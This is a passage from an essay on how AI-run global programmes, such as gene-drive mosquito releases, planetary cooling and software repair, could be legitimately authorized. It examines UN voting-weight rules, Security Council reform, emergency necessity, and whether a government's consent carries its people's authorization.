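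A treaty could compensate states that never join it. Article 36 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a treaty to give rights to outside states, whose assent is presumed unless they indicate otherwise. Under Article 37, the parties cannot revoke such a right if they intended it to be irrevocable without the outside state's consent. The parties to a cooling treaty could therefore promise every country payment for lost harvests without asking any of them to approve the programme. Joshua Horton and David Keith have suggested parametric insurance, which pays whenever a measurement such as rainfall passes a set threshold, so that nobody has to prove what caused a drought. Insurers already sell such cover to governments in Africa and the Caribbean. It would reduce the losses of states that refuse to join, and would probably lead some governments to drop their objections, but insuring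 the others would not amount to obtaining their consent.

The most straightforward approach is to act only where governments have agreed. Software can be deployed country by country. Mosquito programmes could come close to this by using gene drives designed to fade, or by starting on islands far from any neighbour. Researchers have considered São Tomé and Príncipe, off the coast of central Africa, for that reason. The drawback, as with polio, is that the disease may return from places where the programme could not operate.

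### Whether a mandate may override a refusal

Outside the Security Council's powers, no treaty body can give an operator a legal right to act inside a state that has refused. But international law does excuse some emergency acts. Under the doctrine of necessity, a state that breaks an obligation may escape responsibility if its act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and if it did not seriously damage an essential interest of the other side. In March 1967 the Liberian-registered tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground in international waters off Cornwall, and British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn off the oil. Liberia did not protest. Two years later states adopted a treaty that lets a threatened coastal state intervene against a foreign ship in such cases, normally after consulting the state where the ship is registered.

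A worm disabling hospitals might meet the test of necessity, and a narrow repair that stopped it would do little harm to anyone's essential interests. Even then, an operator should ask whether it has to enter machines in the refusing country. Internet providers elsewhere can often block traffic from infected networks, which protects their own users without touching anyone else's machines. States could also follow the *Torrey Canyon* example and agree on the conditions for emergency repairs before the next one is needed.

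Malaria does not meet the test, because the danger is grave but leaves time to ask for consent. A moral argument remains for overriding a government that keeps out a safe and effective remedy while children die. That argument is strong if the government is indifferent, but much weaker if it doubts the safety of a release that cannot be reversed. Outsiders have been confident and wrong about African public health before. I would not let the operator, or the AI system that proposes the release, settle that doubt.

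Cooling is different because every available decision overrides some country, whether one cold country blocks it or a majority imposes it on a country that loses rainfall. Weitzman proposed a supermajority vote for the free-driver problem, and the arithmetic above gives that some support. A high threshold, with irrevocable payments to outsiders, would be fairer than letting the most eager state decide. But the states that voted no would not have authorized the cooling, and it would be false for a treaty to describe them as consenting.

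## Unequal numbers of people behind each state's vote

A high supermajority for planetary cooling would still be a majority of governments, which represent very different numbers of people. In 2026 India has about 1.48 billion inhabitants and Tuvalu, a Pacific island country, has 9,362, according to Worldometer, a statistics website that uses UN estimates. Each has one vote in the General Assembly, so a citizen of Tuvalu has about 157,700 times as large a share in a vote as a citizen of India.

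The General Assembly's rule of one vote per state comes from sovereign equality, which Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter makes the organization's founding principle. Under this principle, no state is legally subject to another and all states have the same basic rights. It does not strictly require equal votes, so the Assembly's rule needs a separate justification. Members of the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, are also sovereign equals, but they vote roughly in proportion to the money they have put in.

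### How few people could carry or block a vote

If all 193 members vote, a two-thirds majority is 129 states. The 129 least populous members, from Tuvalu up to Somalia (20 million people), have about 727 million inhabitants, or 8.8 per cent of humanity. They could outvote the other 64, which have about nine tenths of the world's people. Blocking a two-thirds vote takes 65 states. The 65 least populous have 78 million people, which is 0.94 per cent of humanity and fewer than live in Germany.

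Abstentions can further reduce the number of votes needed, because they do not count towards the total. In the March 2022 vote on Ukraine, 146 states voted yes or no, so 98 yes votes would have been enough. The 98 least populous states have about 3.6 per cent of the world's people.

These are extreme cases, since Qatar, Eritrea and San Marino have little reason to vote together and no such bloc has ever formed. The more ordinary effect is that populous countries have very little voting power. According to the Campaign for UN Parliamentary Assembly's *How democratic is the General Assembly of the United Nations?*, the ten most populous members have about 57 per cent of the world's people and 5.2 per cent of the Assembly's votes. Taiwan's 23 million inhabitants, about as many as live in the 45 smallest member states combined, have no seat of their own, although cooling the planet would affect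 them too.

This inequality does limited damage in the Assembly, which mostly makes recommendations. It would matter more in a regional treaty whose votes were binding. If the sixteen countries of West Africa agreed to decide on releases of gene-drive mosquitoes by a two-thirds majority, eleven governments representing less than a quarter of the region's people could permit a release. But if votes were weighted by population and a simple majority were enough, Nigeria could permit the release by itself, because it has slightly more inhabitants than the other fifteen countries together.

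### The opposite inequality in the Security Council

The Security Council, which can override a state's refusal, favours a few states, most of them large. Its five permanent members have 24.6 per cent of the world's people, but only 7.6 per cent without China. France, with 0.8 per cent, can veto a resolution that the other fourteen members support. India has 22 times as many people as France but no permanent seat, so it must wait for its next two-year term. France and Britain have not cast a veto since 1989, but the other three permanent members still use theirs. On 1 October 2026 the General Assembly met to discuss China and Russia's veto of an American-backed panel of experts on sanctions against Iran, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

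No African or Latin American country has a permanent seat on the Security Council. The two regions have about 1.59 billion and 672 million inhabitants, or together 27 per cent of humanity, according to *All countries*, a table from INED, the French national institute for population studies. Africa has three of the ten elected seats. Kenya's president, William Ruto, told the Assembly in September 2026 that equality "ends at the doors of the security council", according to the Los Angeles Times' *A (permanent) seat at the table of power* (2026). If the Council ever considered authorizing a mosquito programme, five governments could veto it, none of them from Africa, the continent with the most malaria deaths.

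Changing this requires an amendment to the Charter. Two thirds of the members must adopt it, and two thirds, including every permanent member, must ratify it. Governments have enlarged the Council once, from eleven members to fifteen, after an Assembly vote in 1963. France and the Soviet Union voted against and Britain and the United States abstained, yet all four had ratified the change by 1965. But that amendment added only elected seats, so the permanent members gave up little.

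The current round of negotiations on Security Council reform began in 2009. In 2024 world leaders promised reform in the Pact for the Future, which the diplomats who chair the talks described as the most concrete commitment since the 1960s (United Nations, 2025). The chairs have since tried to move governments towards a single "consolidated model", according to their revised paper (United Nations, 2025). By late 2026 governments still had no agreed draft to negotiate over. India had objected in June that the chairs' latest paper misrepresented what most states wanted (Jayaraman, 2026, *India Criticizes UN Security Council Reform Paper, Calls for Text-Based Negotiations*).

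The disagreement is mostly about who would gain:

- India, Brazil, Germany and Japan want permanent seats for themselves and more elected seats. They reject permanent seats that belong to regions as a compromise, according to a transcript from the United Nations.
- African governments want two permanent seats with a veto and two more elected ones, a position Libya repeated at a meeting in October, according to Global Times' *Libya hosts African meeting on UN Security Council reform* (2026). The Biden administration offered support for two permanent African seats in 2024, but without the veto.
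- Pakistan, Italy and their allies oppose any new individual permanent member. Pakistan wants to abolish the veto or at least restrict it severely, according to Geo News' *'Institutional paralysis'* (2026).

India replies that permanent members without a veto would be "second-class" (Outlook India, *UNSC Permanent Members Without Veto Would Be 'Second-Class'*). India has a point, since such members would have no more power to stop the existing five than elected members do now. But more vetoes would give a good proposal more ways to fail. If each veto holder independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a good proposal, it would get past all five current holders 59 per cent of the time. Adding the four candidates and two African states would bring the number of holders to eleven and reduce that figure to 31 per cent. Fairer representation could therefore make the Council even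 less able to authorize action.

Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to hold a debate after every veto. India's ambassador, Harish Parvathaneni, argued on 26 October that this had not deterred anyone, citing 18 vetoes between April 2022 and 2024 and four in the two years before, according to News India Times' *India Demands Text-Based UNSC Reform at IGN Debates*. Wars explain some of that increase, so the figures do not show that the debates have no effect. He also complained that committees under the Security Council decide by consensus, which lets a member block a decision without a public veto. A committee set up to supervise an AI system would probably work the same way, and one friendly government could then stop it from correcting the operator.

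### Other ways of counting votes

If votes were allocated by population, each person would have an equal share, and India would have about 157,700 votes for each one of Tuvalu's. This would formally remove the inequality between people, but it would make countries so unequal that most governments would have no reason to attend. Together, India and China have nearly 35 per cent of the world's people, enough to block a two-thirds vote. Even a campaign for better representation of citizens at the UN does not propose this for now. A directly proportional parliament would marginalize most countries, according to the campaign's *To what extent would populous countries like India and China be able*.

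**By the square root of population.** Lionel Penrose, a British scientist, proposed this in 1946 after asking how likely one citizen is to change the outcome. Suppose each of a country's N citizens votes yes or no as if tossing a coin, and the government follows the majority. The chance that one citizen's vote decides the national result is approximately

√(2 / (πN))

If every inhabitant votes, a citizen's chance of casting the deciding vote in a national election is about 1 in 120 in Tuvalu and 1 in 48,000 in India. On Penrose's measure, a citizen's influence abroad is this chance multiplied by the weight of the country's vote. When each state has one vote, a Tuvaluan therefore has about 397 times the influence of an Indian. If votes were weighted by population, an Indian would have about 397 times the influence of a Tuvaluan. Equal influence requires weights proportional to the square root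 of population, which would give India about 397 votes for each one of Tuvalu's.

The square-root rule would prevent the strange majorities described above. The 129 smallest states would have about 31 per cent of the votes, too few to carry a resolution and slightly too few to block one. The rule's weakness is its assumption that people vote like independent coin tosses. Citizens of a country read the same newspapers and share interests, so large electorates do not split as evenly as coins would. Andrew Gelman and his colleagues showed in 2004 that real elections do not become closer with size as the formula predicts. If the typical margin is the same percentage everywhere, a voter's chance of deciding the result is inversely proportional to N, and votes by population would be the fair rule. The square-root rule is then better understood as a compromise between persons and states than as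 a proof of what fairness requires.

Votes could be weighted by financial contribution. For 2025 to 2027 the General Assembly has assigned 22 per cent of the regular budget to the United States, about 20 per cent to China, about 1.1 per cent to India and the minimum of 0.001 per cent to Tuvalu. India would have about 1,100 votes for each one of Tuvalu's. This would bring voting power closer to funding, which would matter to an AI programme that depended on a few rich funders. But it would make wealth the source of authority. An American would have more than 80 times the weight of an Indian, and the people who live with mosquitoes are often too poor to pay for a mosquito programme. At the International Monetary Fund, where votes depend largely on financial contributions, the largest decisions need 85 per cent of the votes and the United States has more than 15 per cent, so it can block them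 alone.

**By an average of several measures.** Joseph Schwartzberg, an American geographer, proposed giving each country the weight

W = (P + C + M) / 3

where P is its percentage of the members' population, C its percentage of budget contributions and M its percentage of the membership, which is 0.518 for every state. When Schwartzberg (2004) applied the formula, the United States had 9.1 per cent of the votes, China 7.7 and India 6.0. At today's figures, if every state pays what it owes, India would have about 6.5 per cent and Tuvalu 0.17, or about 37 to 1. China would have about 12.5 per cent, mainly because its share of the budget has grown so much. The formula gives everyone something, but nobody can easily explain why the three parts should count equally.

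| Rule | India's votes for each one of Tuvalu's | Weight of one Tuvaluan relative to one Indian |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 1 | 157,700 |
| Population | 157,700 | 1 |
| Square root of population | 397 | 397 |
| Contribution to the budget | about 1,100 | about 140 |
| Schwartzberg's average | about 37 | about 4,200 |

**Combined majorities** require a proposal to pass several counts at once, such as the Montreal Protocol's separate majorities of rich and poor countries. The best-known version for the UN is the "Binding Triad", which the American peace campaigner Richard Hudson promoted from the 1970s. It would let the General Assembly bind all members if the states in favour made up a majority of the membership, of the world's population and of contributions to the budget. India would carry the same weight as Tuvalu in the first count but far more in the other two.

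Requiring combined majorities removes the small states' theoretical power to carry a vote alone, and the large states' power to carry one without them. It also creates more ways to block a resolution. The seven most populous countries could block one on the population count, and the United States, China, Japan and Germany could block one on the money count. Combined majorities therefore favour the status quo. That may be reasonable caution for decisions about mosquitoes, but it is a poor rule for responding to an epidemic.

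The European Union uses a version of this for most of its laws, which need the support of 55 per cent of the governments, representing 65 per cent of the population. This works partly because its members share courts and a parliament. The treaty banning nuclear tests shows why it would be harder at the UN. More than nine tenths of UN members have ratified the treaty, and together they have just over half of the world's people and pay more than half of the UN's budget. If ratifications were votes, the treaty would pass the Triad and bind the United States, China and India, which have not ratified it and whose agreement any such reform would need.

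In a 2017 note published by WFM Canada, the Canadian branch of a movement for world federation, Schwartzberg argued that the Assembly could avoid that obstacle by declaring some resolutions binding when the Council fails to act, without amending the Charter. Such resolutions would need support from the usual two thirds of members, from states with at least half of the world's population, and in a weighted vote under his formula. The legality of this is doubtful, because a body cannot normally enlarge its own powers by vote.

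### The case for equal votes

Emer de Vattel gave the classic defence of equality between states in a 1758 book on the law of nations. He argued that "A dwarf is as much a man as a giant", so a small republic is as much a sovereign state as a powerful kingdom. The comparison supports equal votes for states less well than it seems to, because it relies on the equality of people, and equal votes for states give people very unequal votes.

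A better argument for equal votes is that each state is a distinct community, with its own laws and usually its own languages and history. Decisions that nobody else would notice could end Tuvaluans' way of life. If votes were weighted by population, the other 8.3 billion people could take such decisions without listening to them. Equal votes give small peoples a hearing and something to bargain with. Vanuatu, with about 340,000 inhabitants, led the campaign that persuaded the General Assembly in 2023 to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on climate change. The Assembly adopted the request by consensus, so Vanuatu did not win by outvoting anyone, but so small a country would probably have lacked the standing to lead a campaign in an assembly weighted by population.

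Small island states also have more at stake. Most of Tuvalu lies within a few metres of sea level, so a decision on cooling the planet could affect whether people can go on living there. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. On that principle, a Tuvaluan could deserve more weight than an Indian in that decision, but hardly the 157,700 times as much that one vote per state provides.

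Those who start from the equality of persons reply that borders are a poor guide to how much people have at stake. Liechtenstein and Andorra are small, mountainous states that the sea will not reach, yet each has the same single vote as Bangladesh, which has 178 million people, many of them on a low delta. A Bangladeshi farmer whose land floods loses as much as a Tuvaluan whose house floods. Borders also change for reasons unrelated to anyone's moral importance. The Soviet Union had three votes in the Assembly because Stalin had obtained separate seats for Ukraine and Belarus, and after it broke up the same people had fifteen votes.

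This reply is right about individual losses, but it is weaker where a whole people could lose its country, because that loss does not grow with the number of citizens. An exposed state could have a right to refuse or to receive compensation on matters that threaten it, without having an equal vote on everything else.

Equal votes are also easier to defend when states use them to refuse an action than when they use them to impose one. If 65 small states block a release of gene-drive mosquitoes into their territories, they are protecting themselves, whereas 129 small states with 8.8 per cent of the world's people would be deciding for billions of others if they authorized cooling the planet. Requiring a combined majority of states and population would let small states keep the power to block but not the power to impose. Refusal could still do harm, since a minority that blocked cooling could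 leave people elsewhere exposed to dangerous heat.

### Pressure that no voting rule removes

The American threats before the 2025 shipping vote had a precedent. After Yemen voted against authorizing force against Iraq in 1990, an American official reportedly told Yemen's ambassador that it was the most expensive "no" vote he had ever cast. The United States then cut about 70 million dollars in aid. Rewards are more common than punishments. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent on average when it took an elected seat on the Security Council, and by more in years when the Council was especially important. This is strong evidence that the United States uses aid to influence votes, although it does not show how often aid changed one.

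Secret ballots would help, because no one could punish a government for a vote they could not see. The Assembly already elects Council members this way. But citizens would not know how their own government had voted on releasing insects or cooling the planet, which is a serious drawback if the vote is meant to represent them.

Treaty negotiations have the same problem even without a vote. Benvenisti and Downs doubted that weaker countries in the Trans-Pacific trade talks could protect their citizens against American demands for stronger patents, which would put some medicines out of reach. Tuvalu's dealings with Australia are friendlier. Under a treaty that took effect in 2024, Australia offers Tuvaluans a way to live and work there and promises help in disasters. In return, Tuvalu must get Australia's agreement to any security arrangement with another state or entity, expressly including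 arrangements on cybersecurity. If an American company ran an AI system to repair the world's software, Tuvalu would probably have to ask Australia before letting it in.

States may be more unequal in technical capacity than in votes. Most could not build a system that could run any of the three example actions. Researchers at the University of Oxford counted 32 countries with data centres specialized for AI in 2025, and companies from the United States and China run most of those centres. At the UN in September 2026, Botswana's president, Duma Boko, was among the African leaders who asked for a say in decisions about AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. A say would be valuable, but it would not let his ministries test a system or tell whether the operator's account of a failure was true. They would have to rely on the operator, or on experts from the few countries that could have built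 the system.

If the operator's home state can withdraw the system, it can also threaten to do so whenever other states want to change the mandate, a power that no voting rule gives it. The threat would be mild for a system that patches software, since owners could go back to installing their own patches. For planetary cooling, it would resemble a permanent veto, because other governments would need the releases to continue and might have nobody else able to manage them.

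States have partly solved the inspection problem for nuclear material. Few governments could check another country's enrichment plant, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do it for all of them. Benvenisti and Downs see some hope in pressure of this kind, since powerful states that can no longer rely on formal consent have had to explain their policies and give others more chances to object. A similar inspectorate for an AI system would make Botswana's vote more meaningful, but only if its staff did not all come from the operator's country and could examine the system itself as well as the operator's reports.

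## Whether a government's consent counts as its people's authorization

Fairer vote counts and independent inspectors would improve the agreements that governments make with each other. They would not settle whether a government's agreement carries its people's permission. Many defences of treaties assume that it does, on the following argument:

1. A people authorizes its government to act for it.
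2. The government, acting for the people, consents to a mandate.
3. The operator's authority under the mandate therefore comes from the people.

The conclusion follows only if the authority in step 1 is broad enough to cover the consent in step 2. A customer who lets a bank manage her savings has not let it sell her house. Likewise, voters who choose a government to run schools and set taxes have not obviously authorized it to let someone else's AI system release insects over their fields.

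The argument needs step 1 because one person cannot normally consent for another. In his doctoral thesis, *The Legitimacy of International Law*, Van-Rooyen (2019) concludes that a state's consent cannot by itself make international law legitimate, because the individuals inside the state must also have authorized it. He argues that, as far as consent is concerned, a state's inhabitants are third parties to its treaties, just as other states are. He also rejects the idea that a state is a moral person with its own right to consent. On his view, states matter morally because people govern themselves through them.

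### From a voter to an AI system

Suppose Ghana joins the treaty in the mosquito example, under which the World Health Organization (WHO) runs the releases and an AI system chooses the sites. A farmer near Tamale voted in the last election. Authority passes from her to parliament, the government, its delegate at the talks, the treaty's governing body, the WHO and finally the AI system before mosquitoes are released near her village.

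The Ghanaian voter's ballot was a single choice covering everything from fuel prices to roads, and the candidates probably never mentioned mosquitoes. She may also have voted for a loser. Ghana's constitution requires parliament to ratify treaties, but by then the text is finished, and members rely largely on ministries for information about it. Ghana's delegate had instructions but gave up some of them to reach agreement, perhaps in return for an unrelated concession. Other countries can outvote Ghana on the governing body, which approves general terms. The WHO then interprets those terms from week to week, much as NATO interpreted its mandate in Libya.

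WHO staff then turn the mandate into objectives and limits for the AI system, which may choose sites for reasons nobody in the chain considered. If the farmer asks why it released insects beside her village rather than the next one, a minister can refer her to the WHO, but the WHO may be able to give her little more than the system's own explanation. Every earlier step involves a person whom somebody can dismiss or refuse to reappoint.

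In a 2022 article on global AI governance, the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal distinguished governance *of* AI from governance *by* AI and argued that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum. They said that people who judge AI governance only by its results overlook who decides and how, and concluded that handing some kinds of decisions to AI systems would reduce political legitimacy. By this reasoning, a system that picks where to release particles within limits chosen by elected governments is much easier to accept than one that decides how warm the planet should be. These two roles are hard to separate in practice, though. If governments set a global temperature and the system chooses the latitudes at which to release particles, the system also influences whose rainfall changes.

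Authority and control can fail separately along the chain. Authority follows an old legal maxim that nobody can give what he does not have. If A₁ is the authority voters give parliament, and A₂ to A₆ are the authority of the government, the delegate, the governing body, the operator and the AI system, a valid chain requires

A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … ⊇ A₆

Each holder in a chain of authority has at most the authority the previous one had. If a delegate agrees to something that parliament had no power to permit, the AI system can stay within its mandate and still exceed what voters granted. But the length of the chain doesn't matter if every grant in it is valid.

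The farmer's control weakens as the chain of transfers gets longer. Suppose each of the six transfers has a 90 per cent chance of preserving what she wanted. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the result matches her wishes with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. Parliaments and courts do correct errors, so this is only an illustration. Defenders of treaties can also reply, as Van-Rooyen himself points out, that citizens authorize a state to judge international questions on their behalf, so a state can go against a citizen's preference and still have her authorization. That reply holds if her representatives did the judging, but it does not cover a choice that the AI system made and no representative considered.

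### Governments that no free election has chosen

One objection to the claim that peoples authorize their governments is that almost everyone is born under a government and never explicitly consents to it. In 1748 David Hume called the people's consent the best foundation of government but observed that it had "very seldom had place in any degree". John Locke had argued earlier that people consent tacitly by the way they live, which Van-Rooyen finds unconvincing. He argues that the act of consent matters less than the values it protects, which are people's autonomy and equal standing. If free elections protect those values too, they can authorize a state to speak for citizens who never explicitly consented.

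That answer works only where elections are free. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, classifies political systems using ratings from thousands of scholars and other experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 74 per cent of the world's people lived in the autocracies, up from 50 per cent in 2005.

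| Type of government | Share of humanity | People |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy (free elections, and courts and legislatures that restrain the government) | 7% | 0.6 billion |
| Electoral democracy (free elections, weaker restraints) | 19% | 1.6 billion |
| Electoral autocracy (elections that are not free and fair) | 46% | 3.8 billion |
| Closed autocracy (no real multiparty elections for the top offices) | 28% | 2.3 billion |

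These figures depend on where experts draw the line between democracy and autocracy. Nord and colleagues place 21 countries so close to that line that the number of democracies could be from 74 to 95. India's classification as an electoral autocracy, which its government rejects, has the largest effect on the share of people living in autocracies. Even if India counted as a democracy, that share would be about 56 per cent of humanity.

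States could not avoid the problem by excluding autocracies. Even with the support of the roughly twenty very small UN members that V-Dem does not rate, the 87 democracies would fall short of the 129 votes needed for a two-thirds majority of the General Assembly. In sub-Saharan Africa, where most of a mosquito programme's work would take place, 66 per cent of people live in autocracies. Another 24 per cent live in countries such as Nigeria and Kenya, which Nord and colleagues class as democracies with some doubt.

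*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) rejects state consent as the test of an institution's legitimacy. A central reason is that it is hard to see how consent could confer legitimacy when many of the consenting states are undemocratic and systematically violate their own citizens' rights. *The Significance of State Consent* (Follesdal) still lists the significance of consent by undemocratic states among the theoretical puzzles that a better account would have to address.

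Even if an unelected government's consent does not count, that does not entitle an operator to disregard its refusal, because people who are unable to consent are still protected from most interventions. A surgeon may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency, but may not perform every operation that would benefit her.

The government that stopped Target Malaria's work in Burkina Faso in August 2025 was led by army officers who had seized power in 2022. The researchers had spent years seeking the agreement of villagers near their release sites, so the villagers' permission was arguably closer to popular authorization than the government's refusal was. But those villagers could speak only for themselves. If nobody had to respect the government's refusal, no one could refuse a later gene-drive release on behalf of everyone else.

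### How governments commit their countries

An elected government can often commit its country without a vote on the treaty. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, but since the Second World War presidents have made over 90% of international agreements as executive agreements, without that vote. Congress approved many of these by ordinary law, and others relied on the president's own powers. Barack Obama accepted the Paris Agreement on climate change as an executive agreement in 2016. Later presidents left it, rejoined it and left it again, also without a Senate vote. If a cooling programme depended on one president's signature, the next president could end the country's support for it just as easily.

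In Britain, the government must lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and may then ratify unless members vote against, though no vote is required. However, a treaty cannot change British law until Parliament passes an act, which makes Britain what lawyers call a dualist state. In monist countries such as the Netherlands, a treaty can have effect in domestic law without such an act. Van-Rooyen thinks the problem of authorization arises mainly in monist states, because people in a purely dualist one obey only laws that their own legislature has made.

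This distinction would protect a British computer owner quite well. Accessing her computer without permission is a crime under an act of Parliament, so ministers could not use a treaty alone to let an AI system do it. The distinction would not protect her from planetary cooling, because particles can dim British sunlight without any change to British law.

Referendums let voters decide on a treaty directly. Swiss voters rejected joining the United Nations in 1986, by about three to one, and approved it in 2002 with 55 per cent in favour. Switzerland seems to be the only member whose citizens voted on joining. Its people therefore have a better claim than most to have authorized the Security Council's powers, although few of them probably had AI in mind when they voted.

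When voters reject a treaty, governments may adopt most of its content in another one, as they did with the European Union's constitutional treaty. Member governments signed it in October 2004. In May 2005 about 55 per cent of French voters rejected it, and three days later 62 per cent of Dutch voters did the same. Spain had already approved it by referendum, and Luxembourg did so that July. Governments abandoned the text, but in December 2007 they signed the Lisbon Treaty, which kept most of its substance, including the combined majority of governments and population for passing EU laws. They dropped the word "constitution" and the articles on the flag and anthem. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, the former French president who had chaired the drafting of the rejected text, said the tools were the same and had only been rearranged in the toolbox. The French and Dutch parliaments ratified the new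 treaty without another referendum.

Critics are largely right that governments asked the people, disliked the answer and went to parliament instead, but the governments had a partial defence. The Dutch vote was advisory. In France, Nicolas Sarkozy said during the 2007 presidential campaign that he would negotiate a simpler treaty and send it to parliament, and he won. In polls after the referendums, French opponents most often mentioned jobs and Dutch opponents a lack of information, so it was hard to tell which provisions negotiators should have removed. But Sarkozy's voters were choosing a president on many issues, while the referendum had asked only about the earlier treaty. Where the two conflict, the referendum is better evidence of what voters had authorized on that subject.

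Ireland was the only country to hold a referendum on the Lisbon Treaty. In June 2008, 53 per cent of voters rejected it. The other EU governments then promised guarantees on tax, military neutrality and abortion, and agreed that each country would keep its own European commissioner. In October 2009, 67 per cent approved the treaty. Asking again was defensible because the terms had changed, but the government would almost certainly not have held a second vote if voters had approved it the first time.

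That asymmetry would be dangerous with a self-sustaining gene drive. If each referendum had a 30 per cent chance of passing, a government that could hold three would win at least one with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. The first yes would be final, since nobody could easily recall the insects. A treaty could reduce the risk by requiring a long interval between votes, or two successive approvals before a release.

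### People whom a majority cannot speak for

Suppose Ghanaians voted freely on the mosquito treaty and 60 per cent approved. The usual answer to the other 40 per cent is that they had an equal say and may win next time. That answer is less persuasive for a self-sustaining gene drive than for a software programme that a new majority could end, because a later parliament may be unable to undo the drive's release.

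The 40 per cent might also live mostly in the districts where the releases happen. Van-Rooyen accepts that democratic authorization requires a state to represent the interests of all its citizens and protect their rights equally, and he notes that even democracies often represent indigenous peoples and other minorities badly. A state that followed a national majority bearing little of the risk could easily fail that condition. Requiring a separate majority in the release districts would help, but it would also let a few districts keep malaria circulating among their neighbours.

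Stateless people have no government to authorize anything for them. The UN refugee agency counts more than four million and believes the true figure is higher. Over a million Rohingya refugees live in Bangladesh, mostly in camps in a district where malaria occurs. They cannot vote in Bangladesh, and Myanmar denies most of them citizenship. A release that Bangladesh approved would affect them as much as anyone else in the district. UN agencies could consult them directly, which would be better than treating Bangladesh's or Myanmar's consent as theirs.

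People who are not yet born cannot authorize anything, but others already make decisions for them. English judges can approve a change to a family trust for unborn beneficiaries, normally only if the change benefits them. That test would allow a programme to cool the planet if it left later generations with a cooler climate and a safe way to stop. It would rule out a programme that let the present generation go on emitting greenhouse gases and left its descendants with the danger of stopping. Such a test can show that a decision was fair to people born later, but not that they agreed to it.

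Living voters also change their minds. If Ghanaians elect a party that promises to leave the treaty, their earlier authorization is weaker even before the notice period ends. Thomas Jefferson went further in 1789, arguing that no generation could bind the next. He used mortality tables to conclude that every law should expire after nineteen years. Most people find this impractical for constitutions, but it suggests that the consent behind a cooling programme, which could run for a century, would need frequent renewal.

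### Other reasons for requiring state consent

Several philosophers and lawyers defend a role for state consent without claiming that it directly passes on the people's permission. Lister's *The Legitimating Role of Consent in International Law* (2011) draws on Locke's social contract theory to defend a limited role for actual consent. Lister does not require consent to enforce the most basic prohibitions, which no state may depart from. For much of the rest of international law, he thinks consent is both possible and appropriate because states cooperate under different conditions from individuals.

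No government could ask millions of citizens to sign a contract, but there are fewer than two hundred states, and negotiators do ask each of them. Hume's objection is therefore much weaker between states than within them. Lister's account can explain why Ghana is bound by a treaty it has signed, but it gives much less reason to think that the farmer near Tamale has agreed to the insects, because Ghana, not the farmer, gave consent.

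Besson (2016) argues in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* that a democratic state's lack of consent can exempt it from a law in a particular case, even if the law has legitimate authority in general. She denies that consent gives international law its authority. Her reason for the exception is that people who think carefully and in good faith still disagree about what the law should be, and she expects more of this disagreement between countries than within them. Requiring each democratic state's consent gives their peoples an equal voice. For example, India and Canada could accept the same climate science and still want different temperatures, and on Besson's account either country's refusal to consent would deserve respect. The exception requires that a state respect basic political equality and that its consent be free, fair and informed. The account therefore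 offers much less to the three quarters of humanity whose governments V-Dem classes as autocracies.

Thomas Christiano, an American philosopher, also thinks international law should depend on states for now, because no other institutions are as good at making power accountable to individuals. In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake* (2016), he argues that states share some morally mandatory aims, such as relieving severe poverty and avoiding environmental disaster. Since nobody is certain how best to pursue these aims, a state may refuse a particular scheme if it acts in good faith, has reasons that reasonable people could accept, and proposes a feasible alternative. It must not refuse in order to free-ride or because of beliefs that 97 per cent of well-informed scientists reject. If it does, others may pressure and perhaps coerce it, if doing so is proportionate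 and prudent.

Under this test, a government could reject planetary cooling if it offered a feasible plan for cutting emissions faster, but it could not reject a vaccine because of a rumour like the one that stopped polio vaccination in Kano. The test is useful against governments that hold out in bad faith, but Christiano leaves its application to the community of states, which may include the states that want to run the programme.

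Christiano also requires fair negotiation, in which states have equal bargaining power or power in proportion to their population and stakes. He admits that this can't be fully achieved while some countries are so much richer than others, but hopes that open multilateral conferences and coalitions of poor states, acting like trade unions, can make bargaining power less unequal. David Álvarez objects that democracies are inherently biased towards their own citizens. Christiano agrees that rich democracies have failed poor countries badly, but doubts that this is inevitable. For now, the objection is a good reason not to count American or French voters' approval of an operator as authorization from the people of the countries where it works.

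His argument, like much of the debate, is about when a state must join an arrangement or obey its rules. A state that refuses unreasonably may lose its immunity from a duty to help fight malaria. Its people do not thereby lose their claim against strangers who want to release insects around their homes, because the state could perform its duty in other ways, such as paying for bed nets.

Buchanan and Keohane reject global democracy as an unrealistic standard. They think consent by democratic states is not enough by itself, and include it as one requirement in a more complex standard. An institution must also have what they call epistemic virtues, which let outsiders examine what it does and press it to revise its goals. An institution that meets the standard has the right to rule, so people have reason to support it, or at least not to interfere with it, even if they dislike a particular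 rule.

*The politics of legitimacy* (2010), a critique of their proposal, finds no convincing case that democratic states' consent is necessary and argues that they mistake political disagreements for problems of knowledge. The second criticism is convincing for cooling the climate, since governments with identical data could still want different climates. It is weaker for software repair, where much of the dispute would be about facts, such as how often a patch crashes hospital equipment, and outside scrutiny would probably help more than another vote.

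One can also defend an institution by its results. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy on these grounds even if they are neither democratic nor the product of a free and fair agreement. If a mosquito programme saved hundreds of thousands of children, everyone would have a strong moral reason not to obstruct it. Good results would give people a reason to permit the programme, but would not show that they had permitted it.

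### What would strengthen the chain

Governments could put the mandate to a referendum. This would remove most of the doubt about whether a general election had covered the subject, but it would take time and make agreement harder. Voting in India's last general election took six weeks. If voters in each of West Africa's sixteen countries had an independent 80 per cent chance of approving a mosquito treaty, the chance that all sixteen would approve it would be 0.8¹⁶, or about 3 per cent. Work could begin in just the countries that approved the treaty, but the mosquitoes would cross into the others. A referendum also shows little about what voters want where the government controls the press or the vote count. Referendums are best suited to decisions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as a first gene-drive release.

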